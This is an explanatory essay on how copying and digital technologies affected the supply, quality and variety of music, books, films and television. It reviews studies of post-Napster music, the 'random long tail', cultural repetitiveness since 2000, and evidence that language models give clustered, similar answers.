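More copyright protection isn't always better. Extending it further beyond the composer's death brought no benefit, since few operas lasted long enough for the extra years to matter. Protection can also keep a work from spreading. To stop American piracy of *The Pirates of Penzance*, Gilbert and Sullivan didn't publish a piano score. Warfield says that without a score to play at home or local productions to see, it never became as popular as *Pinafore*, which was widely copied. File sharing later raised the question of what happens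 when protection weakens, by making it easy to hear recordings without paying.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Together, these cases suggest that copying technologies enlarged the arts while reducing employment in particular jobs. The new forms are the clearest gain, since nobody could have made a sound film or a studio album without the technology. The number of works also grew enormously, but it is difficult to say how much of this was due to the technology, because populations and incomes grew at the same time. The job losses were sometimes severe, and the people who lost work often did not gain from the new forms.

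Generative AI differs from the phonograph in that it can make a new work as well as copy an existing one. Cinema pianists lost work to other musicians, and somebody still had to write and play the score. Generative AI can compete with the composer and the star as well as the local pianist, so past growth in demand for human work after a new technology is weaker evidence about the effect of AI than it looks.

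AI's effect on stars may depend on why they earn more than other artists. If it is because they are slightly better, as Rosen thought, cheap works of nearly the same quality should reduce their advantage. If it is because everybody already knows them, as Adler thinks, a large increase in unfamiliar works might make little difference to them and hurt lesser-known artists most.

The cost disease might also apply to fewer kinds of work. Writing a novel has always taken a lot of labour, as performing a quartet does, but a model can now draft a novel in minutes. A live quartet would still take three hours of labour, and would become more expensive relative to AI-generated music. Some people would accept the substitute, as cinema audiences did. Others might value the concert more because people are playing it.

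Paying creators is also harder with generative AI. The 1909 law worked because each disc contained a particular composer's piece, so Congress could require a two-cent royalty on it. When a model has learned from millions of songs, it is often unclear whose work contributed to a new one, or how much.

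## What did digital tools and online distribution do to the supply of new works?

Napster, released in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers without paying, and record sales collapsed. In a VoxEU article, Joel Waldfogel, an economist at the University of Minnesota, put the industry's loss at roughly a third. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) gives a worldwide fall of 70% since 1999. Record companies warned, much as Sousa had a century earlier, that this would dry up the supply of new music. Their international trade body, quoted in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (Waldfogel, 2011), called music "an investment-intensive business" and said piracy made it harder to keep investing in new talent.

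But the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, according to figures from the data company Nielsen that Aguiar and Waldfogel use. They also cite several earlier studies, including Christian Handke's *Digital Copying and the Supply of Sound Recordings* (2012), as evidence that the number began rising in 1990 and rose faster after 2000.

The likely reason is that releasing a song had become much cheaper. By 2010, a musician could turn a home computer into a recording studio with about $100 of software. Labels used to pay middlemen to get songs on the radio. They spent $65 million on this in 1985, when the whole industry's pre-tax profit was $200 million, and promoting one hit single cost about $150,000. Twenty-five years later, many young listeners found new music online instead. An artist could also put a song on iTunes for $9.99, without pressing or shipping any discs.

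Copying existing songs benefits the public on balance, because someone who copies a song instead of buying it gains what the label loses, and people who would never have paid get to hear it too. But if copying discourages musicians from making new songs, listeners also lose, because most people tire of old ones. About one song in seven on American radio came out in the year it was played, and fewer than one in fifty came out ten years earlier. Waldfogel therefore wanted to know whether good new music kept arriving after Napster. Counting releases wouldn't answer this, since most sell almost nothing. Counting albums that sold more than, say, 5,000 copies wouldn't either, because an equally good album would sell fewer copies once people could get it for free.

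### Did music get worse after Napster?

Waldfogel built three separate indices of quality by year of release. One uses 88 retrospective lists by critics from the United States, England, Canada and Ireland, with almost 17,000 entries in total. He estimated the pattern over time that the lists share, adjusting for their different lengths. Because critics are slow to recognise recent work, he left out the year each list appeared and the year before it.

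This index rises from 1960 to 1970, falls until about 1980, recovers in the mid-1990s, falls again until 1999, and then stays flat. Its average after Napster is 23% below its average for 1960 to 1999, mostly because of the peak around 1970. It shows no sign of a decline compared with the trend in the years just before Napster.

At least 300,000 albums came out in the 2000s, and just 500 of them fill three quarters of the places on the 56 critics' album lists that cover the decade. Critics may agree this much because they all recognise good albums, or because they read one another. Their taste overlaps somewhat with the public's, since half of the 50 most acclaimed albums of the decade sold at least 500,000 copies in the United States, and fewer than 1% of albums do. Critics' lists can only show whether the 1990s were better than the 2000s if they cover both decades.

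The other two indices avoid critics and measure what people played or bought. For airplay, Waldfogel had data on some 2,000 radio stations from 2004 to 2008, including the year in which each song first came out. Old songs get less airplay, so he compared songs at the same age. For instance, songs from 2004 made up about 7% of airplay in 2008. If songs from 2000 had made up only 6% in 2004, when they too were four years old, he would conclude that 2004 was the better year for music. The regression makes all such comparisons at once:

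ln s(t, v) = f(t − v) + μᵥ

Here, s(t, v) is the share of airplay in year t that goes to music from year v, f is the effect of age, and μᵥ is the quality of music from year v.

He applied the same method to sales using gold and platinum awards, which the American record industry gives for sales of 500,000 and a million copies. These awards cover only the biggest sellers, but those account for about half of all albums sold.

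The airplay index rises after 1999 to a level it last reached in the mid-1970s, and the sales index, which had been falling since 1970, starts rising around 2000. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Even the losers get lucky sometimes*, found a similar increase since 2000 using digital sales in 17 countries.

Airplay and sales measure use rather than artistic merit, and because the shares for each year add up to 100%, they can show only that people preferred newer music to older music. Waldfogel therefore has to assume that music as a whole stayed equally attractive. If radio stations simply moved toward newer songs between 2004 and 2008, the index would show this as an improvement in quality. Likewise, if file sharing reduced sales of old albums more than sales of new ones, recent years would look better than they were.

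The study also has no comparison group, because Napster reached everybody. NBER's *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012), a summary of the study, notes that nobody can tell whether creative output is as high as it would have been without file sharing. The study is good evidence that the supply of music people wanted didn't collapse along with revenue. It is weaker evidence that music improved, and none of its indices measures whether songs became more alike.

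### The random long tail

Lower costs let labels and musicians release more music. The extra songs were presumably ones that labels would once have rejected as not worth the expense, but Aguiar and Waldfogel argue that some of them are good because labels often reject good songs.

Suppose a label forecasts that a song will earn y′ = y + ν, where y is what it would really earn and ν is the label's error. The label releases the song if y′ is greater than T, the cost of releasing it. When digital tools cut that cost to T′, labels also release songs with forecasts between T′ and T. If labels never made errors, all of these added songs would earn less than the least successful song already on sale. Because labels do make errors, some of the added songs are hits that they had underestimated.

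Economists already had the idea of a "long tail" of slow-selling products, which online shops can offer because they don't run out of shelf space. One estimate is that being able to buy obscure books online was worth $1.03 billion to American readers in 2000. Releasing more works would bring this kind of gain if sales could be forecast perfectly. The "random long tail" is the larger gain from releasing more works when forecasts are poor.

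An example shows how much depends on the forecasts. Suppose musicians have 3,000 songs ready, with quality that follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At the old cost, labels release the 1,000 songs with the best forecasts. At the new cost, all 3,000 come out.

| How much of the variation in quality labels can forecast | Average song, before → after | 100th-best song, before → after | Newcomers in the final top 100 |
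|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.09 → 0 | 1.84 → 1.84 | 0 |
| One third | 0.63 → 0 | 1.75 → 1.84 | about 15 |
| None | 0 → 0 | 1.28 → 1.84 | about 67 |

In the last row, labels cannot predict how songs will score, so their 1,000 songs are a random sample. Adding another 2,000 leaves the average and every percentile unchanged. For example, a song at the 90th percentile scores about 1.28 both before and after. However, the score of the 100th-best song rises from about 1.28 to 1.84, because that song is at the 90th percentile of 1,000 songs but at about the 97th percentile of 3,000. The number of songs that score above 1.28 triples from 100 to 300. The best song improves less, from about 3.2 to about 3.5.

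With perfect forecasts, the top 100 stay the same and the average song gets much worse. In the middle row, which is probably closest to real markets, the average falls by more than half a standard deviation, and the top 100 improve slightly because about 15 of them are songs that labels would have turned down. So we should expect average quality to fall when releases become cheaper, even if the best work is getting better.

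### How big is the gain?

Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the random long tail in music from 2011 sales of digital tracks. They worked out each song's appeal from its market share, then estimated how well a label could have predicted that appeal from what it knew before release, such as the artist's past sales, the time since the artist's first release and the song's label. They based the predictions on the previous year's data to avoid hindsight. The predictions explained about a third of the variation in songs' success.

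Aguiar and Waldfogel next removed the two thirds of new American songs with the worst forecasts, roughly 90,000 songs, and calculated that consumer surplus would fall by $10.09 million. Removing the two thirds that actually sold worst would reduce it by only $0.51 million. The first loss is 19.82 times the second, so they conclude that the random long tail is nearly 20 times as large as the ordinary one. The ratio is 11.57 if they also count revenue and the cost of releasing songs.

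This result is 20 times a very small number. The worst-selling two thirds of songs sold next to nothing, so losing them would hardly matter to anyone. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that all the extra songs released since 2000 were worth about $43 million to American listeners in 2011, or about 0.6% of the $7 billion they spent on recorded music that year. The gain is small because the more than two million remaining songs are close substitutes for the ones removed. The estimate also depends on an assumption about pricing, and the true figure would be higher if Apple and other sellers charged less than the revenue-maximising price.

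Aguiar and Waldfogel put the ratio at more than 15 in the 2015 version of their paper and at nearly 20 in the published version. Most features of the model have little effect on it. The ratio stays between 19.78 and 19.88 whether listeners see songs as close substitutes or as quite different. When Aguiar and Waldfogel assumed in the 2016 version that the number of new songs had doubled instead of tripled, the ratio fell only to 18.3.

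The ratio is very sensitive to forecasting ability, however. Predicting 2011 sales from 2011 data, which gives the forecaster some hindsight, explained 41% of the variation and lowered the ratio to 13. Adding an artificial clue about each song's success raised the share explained to 43% and lowered the ratio to 7.6. Such a small improvement in overall accuracy can matter this much because sales are so concentrated. The ratio depends mainly on whether forecasters spot the few biggest hits, and overall accuracy is only a rough guide to that. Small changes in the forecasting model are therefore the most likely reason the drafts disagree.

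The true ratio is probably below 20. Labels can probably forecast better than the model because their staff can listen to a song and meet the band, while the model uses only past sales and a few other facts. Aguiar and Waldfogel accept that nobody knows exactly how well the industry forecasts. But even if the ratio is 7.6, valuing the extra songs as if they were all slow sellers would miss most of the benefit.

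### Books, films and television

Digital tools made books even cheaper to publish than music. Authors once needed a publisher, but Amazon's Kindle let anyone upload a text and offer it to millions of readers. The number of new self-published ebooks rose from about 10,000 in 2008 to about 150,000 in 2012. Films cost more because they need more people, but online distribution freed them from the limits of American cinemas, which could show only about 250 new films a year. Broadcasters once had room for only about ten new television series a year, but by the late 2010s producers were making hundreds.

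In *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, Waldfogel (2022) applied the random long tail to these three media. He used a simpler calculation than the one for music, dividing the share of sales that went to works with poor forecasts by the share that went to the actual worst sellers.

| Medium | Share of variation in success that forecasts explain | Random long tail relative to the ordinary one | Share of sales from works that exist because costs fell |
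|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 32% | about 20 | no comparable figure |
| Television | 11% | 12.9 | about half |
| Books | 22% | 8.6 | about 10% |
| Films | 57% | 3.8 | about 10% |

Films are the easiest of the four to forecast, even though William Goldman's line that "nobody knows anything" was about Hollywood. One reason may be that studios spend heavily on sequels, which are less risky. Books have a lower ratio than television partly because their sales are less concentrated, so the slowest sellers matter more and the ordinary long tail is larger.

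The figures for these three media are rougher than those for music. Waldfogel had no sales data for most films and series, so he used the number of people who rated them on the film website IMDb. For books he had only *USA Today*'s weekly list of the 150 bestsellers, and he had to assume how many of them would have existed without digital publishing. The last column also overstates the gain to audiences, because someone who watches a series that exists only because costs fell would otherwise have watched something else. The music estimates show how much this matters, since the extra works there were worth well under 1% of spending.

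Stronger evidence comes from the origins of successful works. More than a tenth of the books on *USA Today*'s bestseller lists in 2012 began as self-published titles, and in romance the figure was over 40%. Some of these authors could perhaps have found a publisher, but it seems unlikely that all of them could. Independent labels also released 60 of the 100 best albums of the 2000s as ranked by the music site Pitchfork, up from 50 in each of the previous two decades. In slides for WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, Waldfogel gives the example of Arcade Fire's *The Suburbs*, which the small label Merge released in 2010 and which won the Grammy for album of the year.

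Films are a real example of the difference between rank and percentile. WFDD's *Are Movies Getting Better* ranks films by the share of critics on Rotten Tomatoes who liked them. The 100th-best film of 1998 was a remake of *Psycho*, at 38%, and the 100th-best of 2018 was *24 Frames*, at 94%. Better films can't explain all of an increase this large. Critics probably review far more small films than they used to, and a film that a few sympathetic critics seek out can easily outscore a blockbuster that everyone reviews. *24 Frames* is an experimental film by Abbas Kiarostami, and most cinema-goers would probably not consider it better than a studio thriller.

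The economics blog Conversable Economist, in *Digitization of Media Industries* (2017), similarly objects that measuring quality by what consumers prefer is "a slippery business", although it accepts that Waldfogel's indicators mostly point the same way. Waldfogel's claim is also more modest than the idea of a golden age suggests. He told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that "most of the new stuff is not good", but he argues that more releases produce more exceptions.

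Creators did less well than audiences. Between 2002 and 2017, employment at American book publishers and in the sound recording industry fell by nearly a quarter. Those counts leave out the self-employed, and with them included, the number of people doing creative work rose. Waldfogel found that creative workers' total earnings rose while their average earnings fell. Some of that fall may reflect an influx of part-timers who earn little, but he couldn't say how much.

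### Can people find the good ones?

Aguiar and Waldfogel's model assumes that people can choose from every song on sale without any effort, so its estimate of the gain from a larger catalogue leaves out the time they spend searching. If that time rises quickly as the catalogue grows, more choice could even leave people worse off.

Aguiar and Waldfogel reply that listeners evidently do find new music, because independent labels and new artists account for a growing share of bestsellers. They also suggest that searching may have become more efficient. A radio station that tries out an unknown song takes up the time of thousands of people, many of whom dislike that kind of music, whereas an online service can try it on a few listeners who already like similar songs.

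Ratings by ordinary readers seem to help book buyers a great deal. In *Digitization and Pre-Purchase Information*, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how Amazon's star ratings and professional reviews affect sales, then used the results to calculate what each is worth to readers. Star ratings added more than ten times as much consumer surplus as professional reviews. This makes sense because a newspaper can review only a small fraction of new books, while readers can rate almost any book they buy.

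However, a book needs readers before it can get ratings. The music-download experiment by Salganik and colleagues suggests that a decent song can flop because few people happened to try it early on. Ratings probably help most with works that already have some audience. The works that make the random long tail valuable start with low expectations and little promotion, so they are the most likely to go unnoticed. The many tracks that get only a handful of streams a year may include potential hits that nobody has recognized.

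## Has popular culture become more repetitive since 2000?

As digital tools multiplied the number of new works, several critics came to believe that culture had stopped changing. The music critic Simon Reynolds argued in his book *Retromania* that pop now mostly remixes and recycles its own past. In 2023 Jason Farago wrote in the New York Times Magazine that this century would probably go down as the "least innovative, least transformative, least pioneering" for culture since the printing press (quoted in The Week's *Has 21st-century culture become too bland?*). His test was whether new works broke with the standards audiences already accepted in 1999. He thought some albums and a handful of novels and artworks did, but hardly any plays or poems did.

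*Blank Space* (2025), a book by W. David Marx, argues that culture has become less inventive this century. Harvard Gazette's *You're not the only one who's bored* (2025) quotes his claim that there is a "conspicuous blank space where art and creativity used to be". As the critic Nguyen summarises the argument in *Is the Internet Making Culture Worse?*, companies and online creators produce more than ever, but radical inventions have become rare, and attention has gone to a few big names whom critics now praise for their commercial success. Marx contrasts this with the twentieth century's new art movements and pop genres, such as punk, synth pop and rap.

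The jazz critic Ted Gioia goes further and argues that the arts have got worse, and that this has harmed Americans' happiness and even their politics. Much of the public seems to agree that the arts have got worse. In a YouGov poll, Americans rated the 2020s the worst decade in a century for music, films, fashion, television and sport.

Farago's complaint is mainly about novelty, while Gioia's is also about quality. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni is more worried that a few stars and franchises now dominate popular culture. He says that his figures do not show a fall in quality, and that people have forgotten how much rubbish was popular a generation ago.

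### Sequels, stars and old songs

In Experimental History's *Pop culture has become an oligopoly*, Mastroianni counted how many of each year's most popular works came from an already successful franchise or person.

| Medium | What he counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Sequels, remakes and spin-offs among the 20 top-grossing films | about 25% until 2000 | over 50% every year since 2010 |
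| Television | Spin-offs, or several broadcasts of one show, among the 30 most-watched | fewer | about a third since 2000 |
| Books | Authors in the yearly top ten who had been there in the previous ten years | a little over half in the 1950s | about 75% |
| Video games | Franchise instalments among the 20 bestsellers | 75% or less in the late 1990s | above 75% every year since 2005 |

The change in films is large, though Mastroianni puts the recent share at close to 100% in this article and at 75% in a later one. He counts a film based on a book or television show as original unless there was an earlier film, so definitions that treat such adaptations as unoriginal give higher figures. For example, UVA Today's *Why Are Movie Reboots So Successful?* reports that all ten of the biggest films of 2024 used existing intellectual property. It also includes *A Minecraft Movie* among 2025's sequels,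 adaptations and remakes, although Mastroianni's rule would count it as original.

The book and game figures are less impressive. Most bestselling authors in the 1950s were already repeat bestsellers. Games were a young medium in 1995, and since any hit can have a sequel, the share of franchises was likely to grow as the medium aged.

All four counts cover only the most popular works, so they measure what people consume. The film figure would rise if studios stopped making original films, but also if studios made as many as before and audiences stopped going to them. The counts are therefore good evidence that the biggest hits reuse more existing material, but not that there are fewer original works to choose from.

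Attention has also become more concentrated. The 20 biggest films took about 40% of the revenue of the top 200 until 2015, and have taken more since. In music, Mastroianni cites an analysis by the data scientist Azhad Syed, which found that the number of artists on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, has been falling for decades. *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs* (Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues, 2018) describes a study by Ordanini and Nunes, which found that the number of songs on the chart fell between 1974 and about 2003 while the number of artists rose, and that both trends then reversed. The analyses disagree about the 1980s and 1990s, but both imply that the number of artists on the chart has fallen since the early 2000s.

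Gioia's best-known figure is that old songs made up 70% of the American music market. He reported it in The Atlantic in 2022, using data from the company now called Luminate. The company counts a song as old once it has been out for 18 months, so the 70% includes many songs from the late 2010s.

Streaming data also make old music look more dominant because they count plays, whereas the older figures counted purchases. Suppose someone buys five new albums and one old one in a year, but spends 60% of her listening time on old records. The same habits would give old music a one-sixth share in sales data and a 60% share in streaming data. Radio is a fairer comparison, and Waldfogel's airplay data show that songs from earlier years dominated American stations well before streaming took over.

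The Economist's *Has culture in the 21st century become samey and dull?* adds that the Beatles' lasting popularity needn't be a sign of decline. If some old records are better than most new ones, we should be glad that people can easily hear them.

### Do the songs sound more alike?

Researchers have measured sameness most thoroughly in music, and they disagree. *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral and colleagues, 2012) compared recordings spanning more than fifty years. Many of the measured patterns hardly changed, which suggests that pop was always fairly conventional. But the moves from one pitch to the next became less varied, recordings got louder, and the range of timbres shrank (timbre is what makes a guitar sound different from a piano playing the same note).

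In *The evolution of popular music*, Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about hits. They analysed 30-second clips of 17,094 songs, 86% of those that reached the Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010. Software measured the harmony and timbre of each clip and grouped these into 16 "topics", such as "drums, aggressive, percussive". The researchers then measured each year's variety in several ways, including the effective number of topics.

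Variety in the music charts fell to its lowest point around 1986, when drum machines and loud guitars dominated. It then recovered as rap spread and peaked in the early 2000s, a period when critics of cultural stagnation think culture was stagnating.

However, Mauch and colleagues also found that the style of the charts changed unusually fast around 1964, 1983 and 1991. The last change was the biggest and came from the rise of rap. They found no comparable break between 1991 and 2010, which gives Farago some support. The charts of the 2000s could have been unusually varied while containing little that was new.

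The two teams probably disagree because they studied different songs and measured them differently. Mauch and colleagues looked only at hits and tried to define sounds in terms a listener would recognise. Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, compared Hot 100 songs with random samples of other recordings from 1960 to 2010. They found that hits were no more alike in pitch or rhythm at the end of the period than at the start. Hits did become more alike in loudness, while their similarity in timbre went up and down. None of the three studies goes past about 2010, so they provide almost no evidence about music in the streaming era.

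### Simpler tunes and more repeated words

The evidence that hits have become simpler is more consistent. In *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody*, Hamilton and Pearce (2024) transcribed by hand the main melodies of the top five American songs of each year since 1950, 366 songs in all. They measured features such as the size of the steps between notes and how hard it is to predict the next note, then used algorithms to find the years when these features shifted abruptly. The clearest breaks were in about 1975 and 2000, with weaker evidence of another around 1996.

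| Period | Average step between notes (semitones) | Range that holds two thirds of the notes (semitones) | Notes per second | Notes per bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1974 | 2.3 | 7 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 1975–1999 | 2.1 | 6 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2000–2022 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

Pop melodies now have more notes per second but move less in pitch, and both their pitch and rhythm have become easier to predict. Pop fashions often return, but melodies have been getting simpler for seven decades. The simplification began long before the internet, although the number of notes per second rose much faster after 2000.

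Hamilton and Pearce caution that five songs a year are a tiny sample of popular music, and that simpler doesn't mean worse, since listeners tend to like moderate complexity best. They discuss the theory that when music gets more complicated in one respect, musicians simplify it in another so that people can still follow it. For example, a fast vocal line may need small steps in pitch and a lot of repetition. Producers may also have shifted their effort from melody to timbre, where software gives them far more options.

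The study averages each year's songs, so it doesn't measure how much they differ from one another. Simpler tunes could still be distinct, but a narrower range leaves fewer possible tunes, so some increase in overlap seems likely.

Song lyrics have also become more repetitive. In *Why are song lyrics becoming simpler?*, Varnum, Krems and colleagues (2021) studied 14,661 songs that entered the Hot 100 between 1958 and 2016. They ran the lyrics through a compression program, which shortens text by replacing repeated passages with short references. A score of 0 means the lyrics didn't shrink at all, 1 means they shrank by half, and 2 means they shrank by three quarters. Nat King Cole's "The Christmas Song" scores 0.11. Daft Punk's "Around the World", which repeats its title 144 times, scores 5.42, meaning it shrinks to about one forty-third of its length. The average score rose strongly over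 the six decades.

Parada-Cabaleiro, Mayerl and colleagues (2024), in *Song lyrics have become simpler and more repetitive*, studied 353,320 English-language songs in five genres from 1970 to 2020, a much larger sample that wasn't limited to hits. They tested how well a song's vocabulary, rhymes, structure and emotional words predicted its release year. Two months later, their *Author Correction* (2024) fixed an error in their program, which had set the threshold for a difficult word at two syllables instead of three.

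In the corrected results, lyrics still became more repetitive in general, and the variety of rhymes fell. There was evidence of a shrinking vocabulary only in rap and R&B, whereas the original paper had also reported it in pop and rock. The results for R&B were mixed, since one measure of repetition fell.

The corrected figures also show that some of these changes are small. The lyrical features explain 33% of the variation in release year for rap and 25% for R&B, but only 13% for country, 8% for pop and 7% for rock, so they are a poor guide to when a pop song came out. The songs come from Genius, a website where members add lyrics, and people are probably more likely to add an old song if it is still admired. If so, the older songs in the sample are better than the average song of their time, which would exaggerate any decline.

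### Hits and everything else

Most of these studies use the charts because good records exist, but hits are not representative of music as a whole. Interiano and colleagues compared about 14,500 songs that made the British top 100 between 1985 and 2015 with the rest of a sample of more than 500,000. Over the period, songs in general became sadder and less bright in timbre, according to software trained on songs that experts had labelled. Chart songs were happier, brighter and more danceable than the rest.

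An artist's recent chart success also helped predict hits. Interiano and colleagues trained a program to identify hits in a set where half the songs were hits, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For songs from 2014, the program was right about 74% of the time using only musical features, and 85% when data on whether the artist had charted in the previous five years was added. More than half of all chart songs came from artists who had charted in that period, compared with at most 2% of songs that did not chart.

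Parmer and Ahn also found that the complexity of timbre increased in recorded music overall, but not in popular songs. This fits the idea that musicians used their new software to make more unusual sounds, while the public mostly kept listening to other music.

In his Asia Times review of *Blank Space*, Noah Smith suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. More people may now share a few favourites while the rest scatter among a huge number of niches. He thinks this has happened in television, online video, graphic novels and fashion. In the 1990s, for example, nearly everyone watched *Seinfeld* and *Friends*, whereas the 2010s had many mid-sized comedies, such as *Party Down* and *Letterkenny*, for particular senses of humour. He doesn't think it has happened in books, film or music, but his evidence there is mostly how rarely he finds something good.

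Mastroianni concluded from his figures that the problem is a fall in variance rather than in the average. That seems wrong for culture as a whole, because his data cover only the most popular works, and he describes the bottom of the market as a "vibrant anarchy" of weird books and funky films.

### What could have caused it?

Many writers blame large companies for the repetition. In UC San Diego's *Sequels, Reboots, Franchises, Oh My*, deWaard argues that mergers and the growing influence of financial firms have left a few companies in control, and that these companies prefer to reuse what they own. This makes sense for expensive films, which have to sell around the world. Mastroianni points out that a film made for a worldwide audience has to suit everybody, as a town's only newspaper does.

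But companies that avoid risk may be misjudging what people want. Interiano and colleagues describe research on the Hot 100 in which songs too similar to their rivals were less likely to climb the chart. Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues mention another study in which songs did better when their lyrics covered subjects unusual for their genre. Company control also can't explain why Smith finds so few great independent bands, since anyone can upload a song without a company's permission.

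Recommendation algorithms are another common explanation. The New Republic's *The Age of Cultural Stagnation* reviews *Filterworld*, in which Kyle Chayka argues that platforms recommend things similar to what people already like, so creators copy what the platforms promote. His examples include cafés from Kyoto to Reykjavik that share a look Instagram made popular. The reviewer finds the basic idea hard to dispute, but objects that Chayka neglects other causes and the large part of culture outside these platforms.

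Two studies of Spotify, the music streaming service, give better evidence. In one, a field experiment published in 2020, David Holtz and colleagues recommended podcasts to some users based on their music listening, and to others based on what was most popular with people of their age and sex. The personalized recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29%. They reduced the variety of podcasts the average user heard by about 12%, but increased the variety heard across all users by about 6%.

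Both can happen at once. Suppose ten people all hear the same ten popular podcasts, each on a different subject. If an algorithm instead gives each person ten podcasts on their favourite subject, and no two people share a favourite, each person's listening narrows but the group hears 100 podcasts instead of ten. This is fragmentation, almost the reverse of everyone watching the same thing. The result may not hold for music, and it depends on comparing the algorithm with a list of popular shows, when a well-informed friend might give better recommendations than either.

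In the other study, from the same year, Ashton Anderson and colleagues used an embedding of millions of songs to measure how varied each Spotify user's listening was. People who relied more on recommendations listened to a narrower range of music, and those whose taste broadened over time did so by choosing more music for themselves. This part of the study shows only a correlation, since people with narrow tastes may be happier to let an algorithm choose.

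Algorithms also came too late to have started the trend. In Experimental History's *The Decline of Deviance 2*, Mastroianni notes that most Americans didn't have broadband until 2007 or a smartphone until around 2012, and that many of the changes were under way by then, though he thinks the internet sped them up.

In Experimental History's *The Decline of Deviance*, Mastroianni argues that people take fewer risks because their lives are longer, safer and richer. American high school students are less than half as likely to drink as they were in the 1990s. Crime has halved in thirty years, and Americans move house less often. He thinks art has fewer eccentrics for the same reason. A punk musician sleeping in a flophouse in 1970s New York had little to lose, but someone who could write a good novel today might have to give up a $95,000 salary as a product manager to do it.

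The evidence that caution has made culture more repetitive is mostly that several trends moved in the same direction at about the same time. Mastroianni gives some counterexamples, such as baby names, which have become much more unusual. Smith points out that caution also can't explain why some art forms are flourishing. The number of people doing creative work has grown since 2000, so if caution is the cause, it must affect what people make more than whether they make anything. Cheap tools should also have made people less cautious, since a failed song now costs its maker much less.

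Smith has also suggested that creators can now go straight to the public without impressing other artists. In the *Asia Times* review he adds that subcultures need some privacy to develop before the mainstream copies them, and that artists who work "in the middle of the town square" will make duller art. He hopes small group chats will help. Martindale's theory also implies that art made directly for the public will be less novel, though some of the lost novelty may be the sort that few people outside the arts enjoyed.

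Nguyen blames the decline of criticism. Critics explained Abstract Expressionism to the public, and several directors of the French New Wave were critics first. The Village Voice, a New York weekly, championed disco and hip-hop early on. It depended on classified advertising, and by 1996 it was giving copies away, which raised its distribution from 75,000 to 250,000. Then the advertisements moved to the free listings site Craigslist, and the Voice stopped printing in 2017. One literary magazine paid Nguyen $100 for a review that took more than 40 hours.

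Her theory is partly about how culture looks from outside, because she takes new movements as the sign of innovation, and critics name the movements. If critics disappeared, culture would seem to stagnate even if artists were as inventive as ever. This could explain much of the pessimism about culture, but it can't explain why there are so many sequels.

The growing number of works may itself make popular culture more repetitive. Mastroianni argues that people with a million films to choose from fall back on a familiar actor or series. Varnum and colleagues tested a related idea and found that lyrics were more repetitive in years when musicians released more new music. Simpler songs also reached higher chart positions, especially in those years. Much of the correlation between repetitiveness and the amount of new music arises because both rose for decades. Once the researchers removed the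 overall trend, it fell from 0.71 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The remaining link is modest, and other things that vary from year to year could explain it.

### Is it just nostalgia?

Audiences forget most of the bad work of the past, so an ordinary year now looks poor beside the best of several decades. Mastroianni notes that forgotten westerns and romances made the bestseller lists when *The Great Gatsby* did not. People also tend to love the work they grew up with. Nguyen quotes the critic Sara Marcus, who joked in reply to Reynolds that, by a law of physics, no music will ever matter as much as "the stuff you loved at 16".

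Polls support her up to a point, since people tend to think culture peaked when they were children. But Mastroianni noticed that the youngest adults in a YouGov survey were almost equally likely to pick the music of the 1980s, 1990s, 2000s or 2010s, whereas older generations strongly preferred music from their own era. The young adults may become more attached to their era as they age. If they don't, nostalgia can't be the whole explanation, because many of them prefer music from before they were born.

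Critics have also made this complaint before. Wollen, in *Is the Twenty-First Century a Creative Void?*, notes that "nostalgia for the new isn't new", and that some of the past century's most inventive art reused older work. Mastroianni disagrees, because he has read many old complaints that culture had become stupid but few that it had stopped changing. In 1965 Susan Sontag worried that new styles came too fast for audiences to catch their breath. But Richard Wagner declared in 1849 that "the last symphony has already been written", as The New Republic recalls, and Mill had feared the end of new music two decades earlier. Both were wrong about the future of music, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that today's critics are wrong.

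Another reply is that inventive people have moved to new forms. The New Republic lists podcasts, memes and supercuts (videos made of many short clips) as forms unlike anything earlier. The writer Katherine Dee makes the same argument for TikTok comedy and social media personalities. If talent has moved from film to short video, film could stagnate while culture as a whole did not, and studies of hit songs and top-grossing films would miss the shift. Smith agrees that effort has shifted, but thinks almost none of the many memes he has seen are brilliant. He also faults Marx for saying little about film or the Japanese comics and animation that many young Americans now prefer to American ones.

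The claims about reuse and concentration are well supported, at least for the biggest films and for pop stars since the early 2000s. The evidence that hit songs have become simpler is also fairly good, but there is much less evidence that they sound more alike and hardly any that musicians as a whole have become less adventurous. Whether today's work is worse is mostly a matter of taste, as is whether good memes can make up for the lack of a film like *Indiana Jones*, which Smith remembers as a blockbuster that was also wildly original.

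## Do AI models produce the same few things?

Most of the songs and films in the studies of repetition came out before generative AI was in wide use. AI could add to the repetition if models give different people much the same answer to the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 recent language models for a metaphor about time. Each model answered 50 times, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But this is one of the oldest human metaphors, so the models may be writing what most people would write.

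### Why answers cluster

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word of a text, or part of a word, from the words before it. The resulting base model gives every possible next word a probability. After "Time is a", it might give "river" 60%. This needn't reduce variety, because if 60% of writers would also have put "river", the model is as varied as they are. However, those writers had different lives and were in the middle of different books, whereas a model that gets the same short request from a thousand users can base its answers only on that request.

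The developer then trains the base model on examples of requests and good answers, a step called instruction tuning. Preference training usually follows, in which people or programs judge several answers to the same request and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If two answers are equally good but the judge slightly favours one, repeated training can make the model stop giving the other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each answer and found signs of this problem. The programs that act as judges agreed with people less when the answers were about equally good. Some drop is inevitable, because there is less to agree about when answers are similar in quality.

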